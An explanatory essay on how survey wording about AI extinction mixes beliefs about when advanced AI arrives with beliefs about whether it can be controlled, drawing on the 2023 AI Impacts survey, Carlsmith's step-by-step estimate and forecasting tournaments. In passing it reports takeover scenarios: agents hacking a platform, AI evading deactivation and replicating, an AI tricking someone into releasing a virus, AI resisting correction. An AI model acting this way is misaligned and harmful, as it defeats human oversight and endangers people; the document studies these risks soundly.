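# How survey wording mixes beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive with beliefs about whether it can be controlled

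## Why researchers give low estimates of AI catastrophe, and how surveys ask them

Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers often ask how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a disaster on that scale. Many researchers give a low estimate of a few percent, sometimes far less. These estimates are easy to report and compare, but they don't include the researchers' reasons, which differ considerably.

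Two researchers, Ana and Ben, might both estimate a 5% chance of AI catastrophe for different reasons. Ana thinks AI that could threaten humanity is very far off and may never come, but she would expect people to lose control of it if it did. Ben expects such AI within ten years and trusts engineers to control it. They give the same estimate despite disagreeing about both timing and control, which matter for policy. A year of surprisingly fast progress should raise Ana's estimate and leave Ben's roughly unchanged. A run of incidents in which AI systems ignored orders to stop should raise Ben's estimate much more than Ana's.

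Ana's reason is *capability skepticism*, the belief that AI powerful enough to threaten humanity is far off or will never exist. Ben's is *controllability optimism*, the belief that such AI would probably stay under human control if it arrived.

A third reason for a low estimate is the belief that humanity would survive because killing everyone on Earth is physically very hard. A researcher could hold this belief while expecting powerful AI soon, and even expecting a loss of control (a situation in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system).

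### Researchers who hold these views

Tim Dettmers, a research scientist at the AI institute Ai2, is a strong capability skeptic. In his December 2025 blog post *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he argues from what he calls the physical reality of computation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work. According to OODA Loop, a news site that excerpted the post, Dettmers concludes that AGI may never emerge because the idea ignores the physical limits of computing. Someone can accept an argument like this, and give extinction a tiny probability, without having any view on whether people could control an AGI.

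Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera, reasons like Ben. *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that he compared AI to aviation at a conference in New Delhi in October 2026. Nobody controls airplanes perfectly, he said, but engineers kept finding and fixing problems, and now they control airplanes "pretty well." He thinks AI is partway through the same process. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked the code-hosting platform Hugging Face. Ng saw this, too, as a set of engineering problems to solve.

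The airplane comparison holds only if engineers can still make repairs after each failure. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and coauthor of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, thinks that at some point they won't be able to. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026), published by Scripps News, he said that once robots can build the factories that make more robots, people may silently pass a point of no return, after which they can no longer switch the AI off.

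The same story features Eric Xing, who doubts that an AI could kill everyone even if it tried. Xing is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science. Asked about an AI that engineers a plague, he compared the task to building with Legos without instructions. The sequence, the temperature, the order of the steps and the environment all have to be right, he said, and one misplaced piece brings down the whole thing. If it were easy, drug design would be easy too. He added that blueprints for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but such weapons remain rare because laws and regulators control the supply chains.

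Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, reached a more cautious version of this view. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer and his colleagues examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberate manipulation of the climate) as routes to human extinction. They wrote that they could not rule extinction out, but that anyone trying to cause it would have to overcome "significant constraints."

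Soares is not persuaded by such obstacles, arguing that an AI that could improve itself would find methods no human has imagined. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a clever enough AI could simply trick a person into building and releasing a virus. Xing calls appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving." The dispute is partly about biology and partly about AI's capability. The obstacles Xing lists are formidable for an AI about as able as a human scientist. How formidable they would be for a far smarter AI depends on how smart AI can get, and Xing and Soares may be assuming different levels of capability.

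Real people are also harder to classify than Ana and Ben. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, for his work on neural networks, and now runs a company called AMI Labs. He said in Paris in September 2026 that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are very limited and offer no viable path to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). His capability skepticism is limited to the current approach, since he promotes a different design that he thinks will get further.

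Two weeks later, LeCun gave the other kind of reason, that AI can be controlled. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed the recent incidents, which he called "totally preventable," on badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain AI agents. In Seoul on October 12, he gave both kinds of reason. According to 박 (2026), in the Korean-language article *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft.

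If LeCun answered 0.1% in a survey, readers couldn't tell how much of that estimate came from his belief that language models are limited and how much from his trust in good engineering, and he might have trouble separating the two himself.

Researchers' public remarks also leave the reasons for their low estimates unclear. In Seoul, LeCun dismissed AI takeover as science fiction. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ng called the warnings "much more science fiction than science." Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, said in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) that superintelligence is a science-fiction term, though not an absurd one. Any of these remarks could mean that the machine won't exist, that it won't misbehave, or that it couldn't kill everyone if it did. Ng has also given a number. In December 2023, he told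 a US Senate forum that the odds of AI causing human extinction were roughly one in 10 million over a century. The airplane comparison lets readers guess at some of the reasoning behind that figure, which they couldn't do from the figure alone.

### The 2023 researcher survey

Much of the evidence on what researchers in general think comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (the 2023 researcher survey), which the research organization AI Impacts ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the full account and was published in a journal in October 2025.

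The team tried to invite everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses did not work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

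The survey's response rate was only 15%, so researchers already worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, addresses this concern in *FAQ* (2025). The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents could claim $50, which gave people with no special interest in the subject a reason to take part. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but many of them probably left before reaching the third page, where the survey first mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Only about one respondent in ten described the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines as something like a particular interest of theirs.

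Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate. Highly cited authors were also underrepresented: AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) puts participation among people with more than 1,000 citations at 69% of the average. Grace lists non-response bias among the survey's remaining weaknesses. Still, the evidence counts fairly strongly against the simple explanation that alarmed researchers were heavily overrepresented in the sample.

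Each respondent saw only some of the questions, and the survey software chose which questions and which versions of them at random. This kept the survey short and let the team look for *wording effects*, differences in answers that come from how a question is phrased. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so any larger difference between groups that got different versions of a question is caused by the wording.

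Such effects can be very large. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from a 2023 forecasting study by Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question included example odds of rare events. But a wording effect isn't necessarily a mistake. Adding a deadline makes it a different question, so a careful respondent should sometimes give a different answer.

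### The three extinction questions

Each version of the extinction question opens with "What probability do you put on," names a cause, and continues with "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." One version then adds a time limit.

| Version | Cause named | Time limit | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | "future AI advances" | none | 1,321 |
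| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 661 |
| 100-year | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 |

The general and control versions had already appeared in the 2022 survey. The 100-year version was new.

Each respondent saw only one of the three questions, according to the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). This is fine for comparing groups, but it limits what we can learn about why a particular person's number is low. Nobody gave both a general estimate and an estimate for loss of control, so we can't subtract one from the other for a single respondent.

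Across the three versions of the extinction question, 2,637 of the 2,778 respondents answered, or 95% of the sample. The 100-year version has only 655 answers because the other respondents received a different version. Readers who look up that version alone commonly conclude, wrongly, that only a quarter of the researchers were willing to answer on extinction.

In a separate question, 2,704 respondents (97% of the sample) also assessed the long-run impact of *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which the survey defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question asked them to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)."

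All three questions are broader than "extinction" suggests, because they also count severe disempowerment, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. This weakens the third ground for a low answer. A researcher who agrees with Xing that an AI couldn't kill everyone, but thinks one could take charge for good and leave people alive, has no reason yet to give a low number. To give one on this ground, the researcher must also believe that humanity would regain its power. Grace acknowledges that the answers don't show how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, but says there is some evidence that the share is small, because some respondents wrote in other risks when they had the chance.

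The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ordered from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers, so a minority of very high answers can pull it far above the median. This happened with all three extinction questions, whose medians were 5% or 10%.

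## How one probability combines beliefs about timing, control and harm

A short formula shows how Ana and Ben can both answer 5% while disagreeing about when dangerous AI will arrive and whether people will control it. It has four parts:

- a(T) is the chance that dangerous AI arrives by time T.
- l is the chance that humans lose control of it, if it arrives.
- e is the chance of catastrophe, if they lose control.
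- m is the chance of catastrophe by another route, such as misuse, if control holds.

"Catastrophe" here means what it means in the 2023 researcher survey, extinction or severe disempowerment. Then:

Chance of catastrophe by time T = a(T) × [l × e + (1 − l) × m]

The brackets contain the two ways dangerous AI can lead to catastrophe once it exists. Either people lose control of it and a catastrophe follows, or they keep control and somebody uses it to cause one. Neither can happen unless the AI arrives, so a(T) multiplies both. When a question has no time limit, a(T) becomes the chance that dangerous AI ever arrives.

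A survey answer gives only the left-hand side of the equation, which isn't enough to determine the four unknowns on the right. Even if m is zero, an answer of 5% means only that a(T), l and e multiply to 5%. Any one of those three could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a version of the same formula. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) It leaves out misuse, which sets m to zero, and splits e into two cases. After a takeover, the AI's goals may conflict with human well-being from the start, or they may fit at first and go wrong later without being corrigible (open to correction). Different beliefs can then lead to similar totals. Someone who puts 50% on every step gets 19%. Someone who is sure that the AI will arrive but puts only 30% on a takeover can get 20%. Someone equally sure of arrival who puts 80% on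 a takeover still gets only 15% if they trust the AI's goals.

Growiec and Prettner label such combinations with public figures' names. They chose the inputs themselves to match overall estimates linked to those people, and they warn readers not to attribute the inputs to the people named. For Yann LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01%, they used a 50% chance of arrival and a 1% chance of takeover. A 0.02% chance of arrival and a 50% chance of disaster afterward would have matched his estimate equally well.

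Each factor can also be low for more than one reason. In *AI Survival Stories* (2026), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive. Extremely powerful AI might never appear, because of scientific barriers or because humanity bans the research. Or it might appear but not destroy us, because its goals keep it from doing so or because people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. A researcher who expects a ban would give a low a(T), even if the technology greatly impressed them. Someone who expects an AI that nobody could stop but whose goals are harmless would give a high l and a low e. That person has no great fear of the AI, but isn't optimistic about controlling it.

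### Three respondents who all answer 5%

Suppose m is zero, so that every catastrophe starts with a loss of control. Ana, the capability skeptic, gives dangerous AI a 10% chance of arriving within 100 years. She is sure that people will lose control of it if it arrives, and she gives a loss of control a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. Ben, the controllability optimist, is sure that dangerous AI will arrive within 100 years, but he gives people only a 10% chance of losing control of it. Like Ana, he gives a loss of control a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe.

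A third respondent, Carla, is sure that dangerous AI will arrive and that people will lose control of it. She puts the chance of catastrophe after that at only 5%, because she expects humanity to regain its power.

| Respondent | Dangerous AI arrives within 100 years | Humans lose control, if it arrives | Catastrophe, if they lose control | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 10% | 100% | 50% | 5% |
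| Ben | 100% | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Carla | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |

If the question had no time limit, Ana's answer would rise to 40%, because she thinks there is an 80% chance that dangerous AI will arrive eventually. Ben and Carla would still answer 5%, because they were already certain that it would arrive within the century. If respondents instead had to assume that dangerous AI arrives, Ana's answer would rise to 50% and the other two would stay at 5%.

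The general question counts all catastrophes within 100 years, while the control question keeps that limit but counts only those caused by loss of control. With m at zero, no catastrophes happen while control holds, so everyone gives the same answer to both questions.

The answer to a question about "human inability to control" AI still includes a(T), which is easy to miss because the question sounds like it is about whether people can control AI. Ana answers 5% even though she is certain that control would fail. If m were above zero, the gap between the two versions would be a(T) × (1 − l) × m. That gap doesn't isolate trust in control either, because it also depends on arrival and on the danger of misuse.

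None of these changes separates Ben from Carla. A survey would have to ask how likely a loss of control is, or tell respondents to assume it has happened. On that assumption, Ben would answer 50% and Carla 5%.

| Change to the 100-year question | Factor it moves | Ana | Ben | Carla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | none | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Remove the time limit | a(T) becomes the chance of eventual arrival | 40% | 5% | 5% |
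| Assume that dangerous AI arrives | a(T) becomes 100% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Name loss of control as the cause | the term with m drops out | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Assume that humans lose control | a(T) and l become 100% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Define advanced AI more demandingly | a(T) falls, and l and e may change | varies | varies | varies |

The last row has no fixed answers because a new definition changes what the respondent imagines. A more capable machine should take longer to arrive, which would lower the total probability, but it might also be harder to control, which would raise it.

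### Where the example is too simple

The example treats l and e as the same whenever dangerous AI arrives, but they may depend on the date. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He also guessed that each further year of safety research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. He calls both figures very uncertain. He adds that delay could raise the risk in some cases, for example through war or a "hardware overhang," a stock of computing power that lets AI improve abruptly once the right software exists.

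The wording effects shrink if respondents think later AI would be safer. Suppose Ana thinks that AI arriving after the next 100 years would have only a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, because safety researchers would have had so long to prepare. Her answer for the next 100 years is still 5%. The 70% chance of a later arrival adds 7 points, so without a time limit she answers 12% instead of 40%. If she is asked to assume that AI arrives, she answers 15% instead of 50%. Her answers look much more like Ben's, even though she is as much of a capability skeptic as before. A small wording effect is therefore weak evidence that respondents expect dangerous AI soon.

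The formula also misdates some catastrophes, because it counts one as happening by time T if the AI that causes it arrives by then, even though the harm could come much later. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, distinguish the moment when AI is technically capable from its deployment and from the transformation of society, and years could separate these. Growiec and Prettner also describe slower routes to harm. For example, an AI that has taken over with good goals might cause pollution whose dangers become apparent only later, and then resist changing course.

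Someone might be certain that dangerous AI will arrive in 90 years and think it has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe about 20 years after that. This person would answer 0% to the 100-year question and 50% to the same question without the time limit. The difference between the two answers depends on both the arrival date and the delay between arrival and harm.

Surveys also usually report the group's median, which can hide a mixture of Anas and Bens. In a group of 50 Anas and 51 Bens, everyone answers 5% when asked about the next 100 years. When the question has no time limit, the Anas answer 40% and the Bens still answer 5%. The median stays at 5% because the middle person is a Ben, but the mean rises to about 22%. If one Ben were replaced with an Ana, the median without a time limit would jump to 40%. So nearly half the group can change their answers without moving the median. The full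 spread of answers would reveal such a split.

### Carlsmith's step-by-step estimate

Forecasters can avoid this problem by estimating each step separately and publishing every estimate. The best-known attempt is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The paper considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what gaining power over people would let them do. Carlsmith's argument has six premises about what happens by 2070, and he gives each one a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

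| Premise | Probability | Closest factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | arrival |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | arrival |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | loss of control |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | loss of control |
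| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | catastrophe |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | catastrophe |

Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 5%. The premises match the formula's factors only approximately, and the fifth could reasonably go under loss of control. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the premises at the same point as the table and puts the last two under "existential consequences."

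Grouped this way, Carlsmith's 5% is the product of a 52% chance of arrival, a 26% chance of then losing control and a 38% chance that this ends in catastrophe. Unlike Ana and Ben, he gives no factor a very low probability. If a question told him to assume arrival (his first two premises), his answer would only double, to about 10%. He notes that a later deadline, or assuming that sufficiently advanced systems exist, would raise his figures.

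He admits that his numbers are uncertain. When he used low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises, and he leaves out misuse. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

### Does multiplying steps make the total too low?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which includes Carlsmith's replies, Nate Soares argues that Carlsmith's method itself lowered the estimate. He says people like to sound reasonably uncertain, so they tend to give each step a probability near 50%. Multiplying the probabilities of n steps then pushes the total toward 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two.

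Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) relays a version of the complaint from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who adds that a motivated skeptic will be tempted to list more stages. Yudkowsky had used one of Kaufman's posts as an "egregious" example.

Soares argues that the later probabilities should often be very high, because if the first few steps have all come true, a common cause is probably at work and will tend to make the remaining steps come true too. People who fill in the numbers one at a time rarely adjust enough for this. Soares includes himself among them, having got 77% with a three-step version of the argument and about 69% with all six steps.

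He also shows how much depends on which outcome gets divided into steps. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy, *and* researchers take it seriously and competently. Someone might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which sounds moderate enough, and end up with a 22.5% chance of survival. (Soares offers these as an illustration, not as his own estimates.)

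Carlsmith answers that some conclusions do require several things to happen. The chance of winning the lottery and, shortly afterward, being struck by lightning while a shark eats you should come out tiny. He thinks the case for AI catastrophe needs at least about three separate claims, namely that the AI will arrive, that making it safe is a real problem, and that people will fail to solve it. Reasonable people can be unsure about each of these for largely unrelated reasons. His own three-step version also came to about 5%, though he concedes that this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in six steps. He objects to Soares's survival example because humanity might well survive without all three conditions being met. But he grants part of the criticism, and had been thinking about raising the probability of his fifth premise, since a world in which AI has already done a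 trillion dollars of damage may be much closer to full disempowerment than he had allowed.

Carlsmith and Soares both accept multiplying the probabilities, which is exact as long as each one takes the earlier steps as given. They disagree about whether people can estimate such probabilities without bias. Soares seems right to warn about long lists of steps, and his own two totals illustrate the problem. But that problem can't explain most of the gap between 5% and 77%. Even when both use the same three steps, Soares gives much higher odds than Carlsmith, mainly because he thinks that safe AI is far harder to build and that unsafe AI would almost certainly be fatal.

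Respondents to the 2023 researcher survey answered each extinction question with a single number, so they didn't have to multiply probabilities. That avoids the bias Soares describes, but Carlsmith points out that forecasting a conclusion directly can hide how many things have to happen first. A researcher who answers 5% on instinct may hold beliefs about arrival, control and harm whose probabilities multiply to 1% or 20%.

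## Setting a time limit or leaving it out

The general extinction question in the 2023 researcher survey has no time limit. The 100-year version adds only the words "within the next 100 years." Respondents got one version or the other at random, so any difference between the two groups' answers should come only from chance or the added words.

If many researchers resemble Ana, who expects dangerous AI eventually but probably not this century, the deadline should pull the answers down a lot. It hardly moved them, as the results from Grace and colleagues show. (The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread.)

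| Version | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No time limit | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 points | 5% |
| Within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 5% |

The means are 1.8 points apart. The gap's standard error, the typical amount by which it would vary if someone reran the survey with fresh samples, is √(23²/1,321 + 22.2²/655), or about 1.1 points. The gap is therefore 1.7 standard errors. If the deadline had no effect, a gap at least this big would still turn up by chance about 9% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 3.9 points, so the deadline may have had no effect, or it may have lowered the mean by as much as a quarter.

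### Which capability skeptics a time limit can detect

It's tempting to conclude that few researchers are capability skeptics, but the comparison is too weak for that.

Most people who expect dangerous AI this century would give similar probabilities to it arriving within 100 years and to it ever arriving. If someone gives 95% to eventual arrival and 90% to arrival within 100 years, adding the time limit would lower their answer from 5% to 4.7%. Many respondents probably expect it this century, since their combined forecast gave HLMI an even chance of being feasible by 2047. The time limit should therefore make little difference to the group's answers, whether or not its members trust engineers to control AI.

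The deadline also helps identify only the capability skeptics who expect dangerous AI to arrive late, not those who doubt it will ever arrive. Suppose Dora gives dangerous AI a 10% chance of ever arriving, and thinks that if it hasn't come within 100 years it never will. She would answer 5% to both versions, just like Ben. Anyone persuaded by Tim Dettmers's argument that physical limits may rule out AGI for good could be in Dora's position.

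Late-arrival skeptics as extreme as Ana seem to be rare in the sample. Her answer rises from 5% to 40% when the deadline is removed. If one respondent in 20 were like her and nobody else's answer changed, the mean would rise by about 1.8 points, which is the observed gap. Even if the true gap were at the top of the confidence interval, only about one respondent in nine could be like her.

Milder cases could be common. In the variant where Ana expects later AI to be much safer, her answer rises only from 5% to 12%. A quarter of the sample would have to answer as she does to produce a 1.8-point gap, and more than half to produce a 3.9-point gap.

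A comparison of means shows little about people with very low estimates, whose reasons are the ones in question. If half the respondents answered 0.1% with the deadline and 1% without it, their estimates would differ tenfold, but the mean would move by less than half a percentage point. Comparing the share of answers below 1% in each version would be a better test.

### Do respondents notice the time limit?

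So far I have assumed that respondents think about the period in the question. Perhaps they don't.

Psychologists call this scope insensitivity, meaning that people react to the kind of event a question describes and pay little attention to its size or duration. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that ordinary forecasters gave the Assad regime in Syria a 40% chance of falling within three months and a 41% chance of falling within six. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 15% and 24%.

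If AI researchers answer like the ordinary forecasters, the small gap has nothing to do with when they expect dangerous AI to arrive. They may be turning a general sense of how worrying AI is into a number, whatever the deadline. Some may also read an undated question as being about their own or their children's lifetimes, in which case the 100-year version would cover a longer period.

People can certainly respond to dates when the dates are in front of them. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, asked for forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Its 169 participants included both superforecasters and specialists, and they worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes. Hadshar gives the median forecasts:

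| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

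The tournament counted the last outcome as extinction. On the extinction question, the superforecasters' median for 2100 is 3,800 times their median for 2030. More than nine-tenths of the risk they forecast falls after 2050, compared with a bit under two-thirds for the experts. This is roughly what one would expect if the superforecasters thought dangerous AI would take longer to arrive. The two main arguments in their teams' write-ups were about whether dangerous AI would arrive in time and whether AI would have any plausible means of killing everyone.

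A later time limit can matter even when respondents are told to assume when AGI arrives, though. In a follow-up survey, participants assumed that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters put extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the AI experts' median rose only from 6% to 7%. Since everyone assumed the same arrival, the superforecasters' increase must come from expecting control to fail later or the harm to take longer.

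None of this rules out scope insensitivity in the 2023 researcher survey. Tournament participants had months to think and saw several dates, while each survey respondent saw one version of one question. A ten-year version would have helped test for it. If the mean had also been near 14%, respondents would clearly have been ignoring the deadline. If it had been near 2%, the small effect of the 100-year limit would be much better evidence that respondents expect most of the danger this century.

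### The adversarial collaboration

The tournament's superforecasters and experts had argued for months without persuading each other. To find out why, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They called the project an adversarial collaboration, meaning that people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement. A journal version of the paper appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

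Eleven participants were "skeptics," nine superforecasters and two specialists. The other 11 were "concerned" specialists. The team found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. Unlike the 2023 researcher survey, the question didn't count an AI takeover that leaves most people alive, so one concerned participant lowered their answer from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers without extinction. That change of mind would have been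 no reason to lower an answer in the researcher survey.

The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, and several of those who lowered their estimates credited news outside the project, such as politicians taking AI risk more seriously.

At a participant's suggestion, the team also asked both groups about the next 1,000 years, and their answers were much closer. The skeptics put the chance of severe harm from AI at 30%, and the concerned group at 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) presented this as a sign that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period.

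But the long-range question changed the harms as well as the dates. Besides extinction, it counted the human population falling by half, and median well-being falling below 4 on a 10-point scale, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. (The median country scored about 5.7 at the time.) Someone who compares 0.12% with 30% is therefore looking at two changes at once. Fortunately, the team also asked about the wider list for shorter periods:

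| Question | Skeptics' median | Concerned median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Any harm on the wider list before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Any harm on the wider list, 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Any harm on the wider list, 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any harm on the wider list within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Widening the list of outcomes to include milder harms, while keeping the 2100 deadline, raises the skeptics' estimate from 0.12% to 7.6%, a factor of about 60. Extending the deadline to 1,000 years then raises it to 30%, a factor of four. Most of the proportional increase therefore comes from counting milder harms. In percentage points, however, the wider list increases the gap between the groups from 20 to 27, and the longer period then reduces it to 10.

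(The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40%, more than their 30% for the whole 1,000 years. Medians of separate questions don't have to add up, and with 11 people per group they can be some way off.)

The two groups may have had different disasters in mind. For the period before 2100, the skeptics' highest estimate on the list was 4%, for people using AI to make life miserable, for example through a global surveillance state. Their medians for the three routes to extinction totaled 0.06%, while the concerned group's totaled 15.5%, mostly from AI killing everyone intentionally. The team didn't ask for this breakdown over 1,000 years, so the 30% and 40% figures, though close, could be predictions of quite different disasters.

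### Were the skeptics capability skeptics?

On one definition of advanced AI, the skeptics and the concerned group barely differed on whether it would arrive by 2100. The team defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The skeptics gave it a 90% chance of arriving by then, slightly more than the concerned group's 88%.

Yet when the team asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future and have at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics said never.

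Some of the skeptics' reasons for expecting a gap of roughly 350 years between powerful AI and displacement concern capability. They expected that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, and that progress would be slow in robotics, without which an AI would struggle to gain power in the physical world. They also doubted that AI would transform the economy soon. Their median estimate of the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 was 2%, compared with 43% for the concerned group.

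Other answers are about control. Skeptics thought AI might remain a tool, or that people or other AIs would keep it in check. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, perhaps because people decided against it. One skeptic, under the pseudonym James, combined the reasons, saying that superintelligence would take longer to arrive, then take time to become misaligned, and then need a long time to kill everyone.

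A rough calculation suggests that timing can't explain the whole difference. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and an 88% chance of powerful AI, which implies about a 23% chance of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives. For the skeptics to share that view of the danger and still answer 0.12%, they would have to give dangerous AI only about a 0.5% chance of arriving by 2100. That's possible if "dangerous" means something far beyond the team's definition of powerful AI. If it means powerful AI itself, the skeptics' 90% chance of its arrival implies a catastrophe risk of about 0.13% after arrival, and nearly all of their low estimate comes from beliefs about control and harm.

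So "capability skeptic" describes them accurately only if it specifies the level of capability they doubted. They expected AI that beats people at most mental work this century, but doubted that AI able to overpower humanity would follow soon. The displacement question is an unreliable measure of that second belief. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether displacement would include people choosing to follow AI advisers that served them well, or people gradually merging with AI. The institute acknowledged that its definition of takeover might not match people's intuitions.

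The participants also encountered the confounding themselves. Ten thought explosive economic growth by 2070 would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower it, and four saw no effect. Two concerned participants, "Vincent" and "Stella," gave very different estimates of the risk if such growth happened. Vincent reasoned that it would mean very powerful AI, and put the risk at 60%. Stella noticed that the question excluded output from AI outside human control, so she thought the growth would show that people had learned to control powerful AI, and put the risk at 1%.

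The question that would do most to bring the groups together was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. This question contained a similar mixture, since a yes would be evidence of both greater capability and weaker control. The median skeptic gave a yes a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. Even so, learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and concerned participant.

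Nine of the project's 11 skeptics were superforecasters, so it is better evidence about how careful generalists reach a low estimate than about why AI researchers do. Its participants were also chosen because they disagreed strongly, so their medians aren't estimates for any wider group.

### Two claims of 10% in September 2026

In September 2026, two AI safety researchers gave similar-sounding estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade," according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the risk at 10% or more in a video and called that figure "ridiculously high," but the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing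 self-improving systems despite safety risk*, gives no time limit for his estimate.

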